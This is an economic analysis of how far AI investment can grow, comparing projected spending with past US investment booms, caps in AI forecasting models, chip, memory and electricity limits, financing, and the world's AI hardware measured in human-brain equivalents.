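Spending is unlikely to keep doubling. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI investment will rise to 1.3% of world GDP in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that the five largest American cloud companies will raise their capital spending by 44% in 2027, to $1,090 billion. If world AI investment grew by 44% a year, it would pass 10% of world GDP in about seven and a half years.

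When the share stops rising, computing purchases can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper and the economy gets larger. The capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the share stayed constant and world output grew at 5% a year, purchases would grow 1.6-fold a year with performance per dollar rising at its recent 49% a year. They would grow 1.4-fold a year at the slower long-term rate, which according to Epoch AI has been a doubling about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. At these rates, a tenfold increase in purchases would take five to seven years, instead of two and a half at the current pace.

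This slowdown could carry over to AI progress. According to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured in human working time, has grown exponentially, as has the computing that OpenAI uses for research and development. The paper's model implies that the two growth rates are proportional. If so, a fall in computing growth from 2.5-fold to between 1.4-fold and 1.6-fold would cut the growth rate of task length to between a third and a half of what it was. A company could delay the slowdown by moving computers from serving customers to research, but only until it had moved them all.

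Growth in spending also depends on hardware getting cheaper. According to *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026), spending on training has been growing fivefold a year. In the paper's model, that pace would be faster than the most profitable one if hardware stopped improving, even if algorithms kept improving. A stall in chip technology would therefore weaken the case for spending more, and each dollar would buy less computing than if chips had kept improving.

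### What past booms suggest

Goldman Sachs found that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP. Its forecast for US AI investment in 2028 is within that range, at 2.8%.

Other sources give different figures for the same booms, partly because some report averages and others peaks. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives averages over whole booms. Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (2026) gives peaks for telecoms and housing, and *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, by the investor Tunguz, gives a peak for railroads.

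| US investment boom | Average share of US GDP | Peak share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 2.4% (1865–1890) | 6% |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–1925) | – |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–1973) | – |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.2% (2000) |
| Housing | – | 6.6% (2005) |
| AI data centres, projected | 3.63% (2025–2032) | – |

Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 projection for AI assumes that the US completes 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032 and has begun paying for another 118, at a total cost of $10.3 trillion. The projection in his March draft was 2.8% of GDP. The September projection would make AI a larger investment boom, relative to the economy, than canals, railroads, electrification, highways or telecoms.

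The $10.3 trillion is a much smaller share of world output than of US GDP, because the US produces about a quarter of world output. Spread over eight years, it is $1.3 trillion a year, or 1% of 2026 GWP. A ceiling of 5% of US GDP would allow the US alone to spend about 1.25% of GWP. For the whole world to spend 5% of GWP, other countries would have to invest as large a share of their output as the US does in its largest booms, and no past boom in the table is evidence that they would.

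These precedents also reflect what investors chose to spend, rather than the most the economy could afford. Telecom investment stopped growing because demand was lower than expected, not because the US had run out of money. Slok is concerned about a fall in spending after the boom. He expects spending by the largest cloud companies to rise from 1.4% of US GDP in 2025 to 3.1% in 2027, or 0.85 percentage points a year. Housing investment rose by 0.5 points a year at its fastest, and its fall from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3.0% at the end of 2008 made the recession severe. In *The AI spending boom terrifies me*, the historian Ahamed (2026) compares the AI boom with the railroad boom of the 1870s, which he estimates at 2% to 3% of GDP and which ended in the crash of 1873.

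Governments can spend much more in an emergency. The US spent more than a third of its GDP on the military at the height of the Second World War. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a smaller effort, in which the US government pools private companies' computing power and spends the same fraction of GDP as it did at the peak of the atomic bomb or Moon landing programmes. It concludes that such a project could train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027.

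Private spending has since brought that within reach. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, a training run of that size would occupy about 8 million H100-equivalents for a year, or a sixth of the total expected by the end of 2026. With 16-bit numbers, it would take twice as many. But the chips belong to many companies, so it might still take a government to bring them together.

### Spending limits in forecasting models

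Models that forecast AI progress need an explicit limit on spending, or projected spending would eventually exceed world output. Some limit the cost of one training run, the computation that produces a single AI model. Others limit spending on all the world's computing hardware, which is much larger.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain as a guide to how much computation this would take. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two to two and a half years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* says that she used the atomic bomb and Moon landing programmes as reference points, and it considers $1 billion in 2025 too high. One percent of US GDP is about $320 billion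 in 2026, and at Cotra's pace spending would not reach that level until the 2040s.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could take over human work caps yearly spending on all computing at 10% of gross world product. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he reasons that about 60% of GDP goes to wages, so if AI did the work of human brains, the world might pay a comparable share for the chips. He lowered this to 10% to allow for other costs and because AI might earn less than workers do now. Parts of his draft still use 30%, which shows that the argument supports only a rough figure. The cap seldom affects his results, because AI can usually do all cognitive work before spending gets that high.

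Davidson also assumes that one training run could use at most about 10% of the world's computing in a year, for example 30% of it for four months. Combined with the 10% cap on total spending, this allows a run costing 1% of GWP, four times Cotra's limit. He defends a high limit because AI would already be producing tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. Training runs could also keep growing for a while after total spending had levelled off, by taking a larger share of it.

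In Epoch AI's GATE model, which has no fixed cap on AI investment, a hypothetical planner divides world output between consumption, ordinary investment and AI to maximize people's consumption over time. With default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of output to AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) similarly puts optimal AI investment at $25 trillion in 2025, or 24% of world output. The optimal share falls to about 15% if investors are unsure how much work AI can automate and developers capture only part of the benefit.

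| Model | What the share covers | Share of GWP | Amount at 2026 GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | One training run | 0.25% | $0.3 trillion |
| Davidson | One training run | 1% | $1.3 trillion |
| Davidson | All computing hardware, per year | 10% | $12.8 trillion |
| GATE, with uncertainty and lost benefits | All AI investment, per year | 15% | $19 trillion |
| GATE, default | All AI investment, per year | 20% to 24% | $26 trillion to $31 trillion |

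The GATE results depend on how much full automation would be worth. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a few years would justify enormous spending. Potlogea and Ho could not fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. They suggest that the reason might be regulation, taxes or the difficulty of automating physical work, or that the model might be wrong in ways investors can see. They still take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But the model's figure for investment in 2025 is around a hundred times the actual level, so it is more useful as evidence that large sums could be worth spending than as a forecast.

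### Prices, factories and power

Dividing a budget by today's cost assumes that buying more doesn't change the cost, which is reasonable for one company's order but not for the whole world's. In the technical paper for its model, *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI assumes that the cost per unit of computing rises with investment, because suppliers can't expand quickly without extra expense. If a rush to spend 5% of GWP doubled the cost per gigawatt, the money would buy 78 gigawatts instead of 156.

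The memory shortage of 2026, for example, has so far only slowed the fall in the cost of AI computing, but it still brings the ceiling closer because higher prices use up part of the budget without adding capacity.

Physical limits on production may matter more than prices. AI chip production can grow only as fast as the slowest of a few suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, three companies make most of the chips' high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Epoch AI thinks high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025.

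Davidson estimated how quickly the world could expand chip production if it tried as hard as it could. His evidence was only loosely relevant, as he acknowledged:

- A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubled in that time, output would grow by 15% to 42% a year.
- TSMC's revenue grew by 15% a year from 2011 to 2021, and by about a third a year from 2019 to 2021.
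- Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew by 22% to 57% a year. Countries achieved this partly by refitting existing factories, which would not work for advanced chips.

He settled on about 25% a year for the number of chips, with a plausible range of 11% to 49%.

AI chips have grown much faster than this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, and that the computing capacity of those shipments doubled. Much of the growth in AI chips comes from taking factory capacity away from other products, a possibility Davidson recognised, and this can't continue indefinitely. Gartner's forecast puts AI data centres at 36.5% of the world's chip revenue in 2026, so their share could rise at most 2.7-fold.

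After that, AI chip production could grow no faster than the whole chip industry. If AI investment first rose 2.7-fold, from 0.9% of GWP to about 2.5%, and then grew at Davidson's 25% a year while world output grew at 5%, it would take another eight years to reach 10% of GWP. This is a rough calculation, because revenue is a poor measure of factory capacity when memory prices are so high. But it suggests limits on production could keep spending well below 10% of GWP for a decade or so, even if buyers were willing to spend more.

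Electricity is also a limit. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put US data centres at about 50 gigawatts, with another 36 under construction, and noted that a grid connection can take several years. He calculates that his 183-gigawatt buildout would use about as much electricity as all US homes combined. Spending 10% of GWP a year on computing would add 1.7 times that much demand every year.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the computing used for each leading model could keep growing at current rates until around 2030 without hitting fundamental limits in chip manufacturing or energy. Experts disagree about what happens after that. This growth per model could happen even if total computing faces tighter limits, because one model can take a growing share of the world's chips.

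### Returns and financing

Investors will keep buying hardware only if they expect to profit from it. Wachter and Wachter therefore infer from companies' spending how productive those companies must expect AI to be.

They start with the five largest American cloud companies, which invested $155 billion in 2022. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and this spending only replaced what wore out, the companies' capital was worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they will invest an estimated $2,452 billion. In the model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity is multiplied by M, the companies must replace one year's wear on the old capital, expand the capital M-fold, and then replace three years' wear on the larger amount:

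**2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (M − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × M]**

This gives M = 2.7, so the investment makes sense only if AI makes these companies' capital and labour about 2.7 times as productive. The 2027 spending figure is an estimate, but M would still be 2.4 if spending stayed at its 2026 level of $755 billion.

Wachter and Wachter then consider further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance of happening. The last column shows the yearly investment needed to maintain the capital afterwards.

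| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

With no further jump, the five companies would cut their investment to well below its 2026 level. Even with two more jumps, they would invest only 2.5% of 2026 GWP a year once they had finished expanding. Spending could be higher during the expansion. In a version of the model where companies adjust immediately, it reaches $5.8 trillion in 2029, or 4.5% of GWP. So even a view of AI much more optimistic than current spending implies does not justify sustained spending of 10% of GWP.

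The calculation shows what companies must believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point to the late 1990s, when companies built more fibre-optic networks than demand justified. Companies may also overinvest because each hopes to win the same market. But cautious managers may be investing too little.

Their assumptions also imply how much AI hardware would have to earn at any level of spending. If investors require a return of 15% a year and the equipment loses 25% of its value each year, it must earn 40% of its value each year after running costs. A company that spends $1 a year indefinitely ends up with $4 of equipment, which must earn $1.60 a year. Spending 1% of GWP a year would therefore require AI hardware to earn about $2 trillion a year. Spending 5% would require $10 trillion, and 10% would require $20 trillion, or about 40% of what the world's workers earn. Davidson's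 cap is affordable only if, as he envisioned, AI does a large part of human work and its owners collect the proceeds.

The owners of computing hardware might not collect the gains it produces. Electric motors greatly raised factories' productivity, but power companies sold electricity at regulated rates per kilowatt-hour and could not charge more to the factories that gained most, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. If competition pushes the price of AI computing close to its cost, most of the benefit will likewise go to users, and investors will spend much less than would be best for society.

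Even a profitable investment needs financing in advance. The five companies' capital spending is growing faster than the cash from their operations. *Financing the AI boom*, by Bank for International Settlements economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), describes a shift from cash flow to debt. Van Nieuwerburgh quotes Morgan Stanley's estimate that the largest cloud companies' additional computing will cost $2.9 trillion from 2025 to 2028, with outside investors providing more than half. About $800 billion would come from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system.

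Outside money is easier to raise for buildings than for chips. Lenders typically finance 70% to 80% of a data centre's property and power equipment, because a large company signs a long lease. Chips account for most of the cost but make worse security, since a new generation can quickly reduce their value. Brookings reports in *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government guarantee to help with financing, then softened the proposal after criticism. The US government supported the first transcontinental railroad, and public money could similarly allow more spending on computing if private lenders pull back.

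Total investment is a harder limit. Wachter and Wachter put US private investment in buildings, equipment and software at about $5.5 trillion in 2026, or 17% of GDP. If AI investment reached 5% of GDP and total investment did not rise, AI would take almost 30% of the total. At 10% of GDP, it would take well over half, leaving much less for housing, factories and everything else. Total investment could rise if households consumed less or foreign savers lent more, but either would probably require higher interest rates.

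### If AI makes the economy larger

All these ceilings are shares of output, so their dollar values rise if AI speeds up growth. In the GATE model, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI could do 30% of economically useful tasks. When they included investor uncertainty, lost benefits and workers unable to change jobs, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of these tasks.

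The model has a poor record on timing. With its default settings, it predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Nordhaus's tests show no decisive sign of such an acceleration in US data.

A larger economy would also postpone the ceiling only briefly. If output were 58% higher, as in Wachter and Wachter's most extreme scenario, 10% of output would also be 58% higher, and spending that doubles every year would reach that level eight months later. With the 5% gain in their mildest scenario, the delay would be four weeks. Only a lasting rise in the growth rate would make much difference. If output grew by 20% a year and performance per dollar by 49%, a constant share of output would buy 1.8 times as much computing each year as the year before, still less than the recent growth of 2.5 times a year.

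### The world's hardware in human brains

These quantities can also be compared with the human brain. AI Impacts collected estimates of the computing speed needed to match one brain, which ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOPS, with a median of 10^18. Dividing its estimate of world capacity in 2015, 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPS, by the median gives the equivalent of 200 to 1,500 brains. Dividing the highest capacity by the lowest brain estimate gives 50 million brains, or about 1% of the world's human population.

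The table repeats the calculation for the 49 million H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026, treating them all as H100s. It includes the 10^15 FLOPS figure that Davidson uses for the brain.

| Arithmetic | World AI chips (operations per second) | Brains at 10^18 | Brains at 10^15 | Brains at 3 × 10^13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, tensor cores | 9.7 × 10^22 | 97,000 | 97 million | 3.2 billion |
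| 16-bit, tensor cores | 4.9 × 10^22 | 49,000 | 49 million | 1.6 billion |
| 32-bit, ordinary circuits | 3.3 × 10^21 | 3,300 | 3.3 million | 110 million |

The choice of precision changes the answer thirtyfold, and nobody knows which precision is right for a brain, because brains do not store numbers in bits. AI Impacts based its 2015 capacity on prices for 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, so the last row is the closest match to its original calculation. By that measure, the number of brains at the median estimate has at least doubled since 2015. Comparing the original range with the 8-bit row would suggest a rise of 65-fold or more, but much of that rise would come from the lower precision.

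The brain's computing power is far more uncertain. If it is 10^25 FLOPS, the highest estimate, all the world's AI chips together would match about 1% of one brain. Assuming $39,000 per H100-equivalent and 8-bit precision, enough hardware to match one brain would cost about $20 million at the median estimate, $20,000 at Davidson's and $600 at the lowest. 1% of GWP would buy 65,000 brain-equivalents a year at the median estimate and 65 million at Davidson's.

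These comparisons use peak speed, and running minds on the hardware would also require software as efficient as the brain. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adds that most computing capacity will probably not be used at all, let alone to run minds. The paper's "highly conservative" scenario has the world's computing capacity levelling off at about 10^23 FLOPS around 2033. AI chips alone will almost reach that level by the end of 2026, counted in 8-bit operations. In a much larger scenario, the world spends about $5 trillion a year on AI chips, which the paper describes as rather high. That is 3.9% of 2026 GWP, excluding servers, buildings and power.
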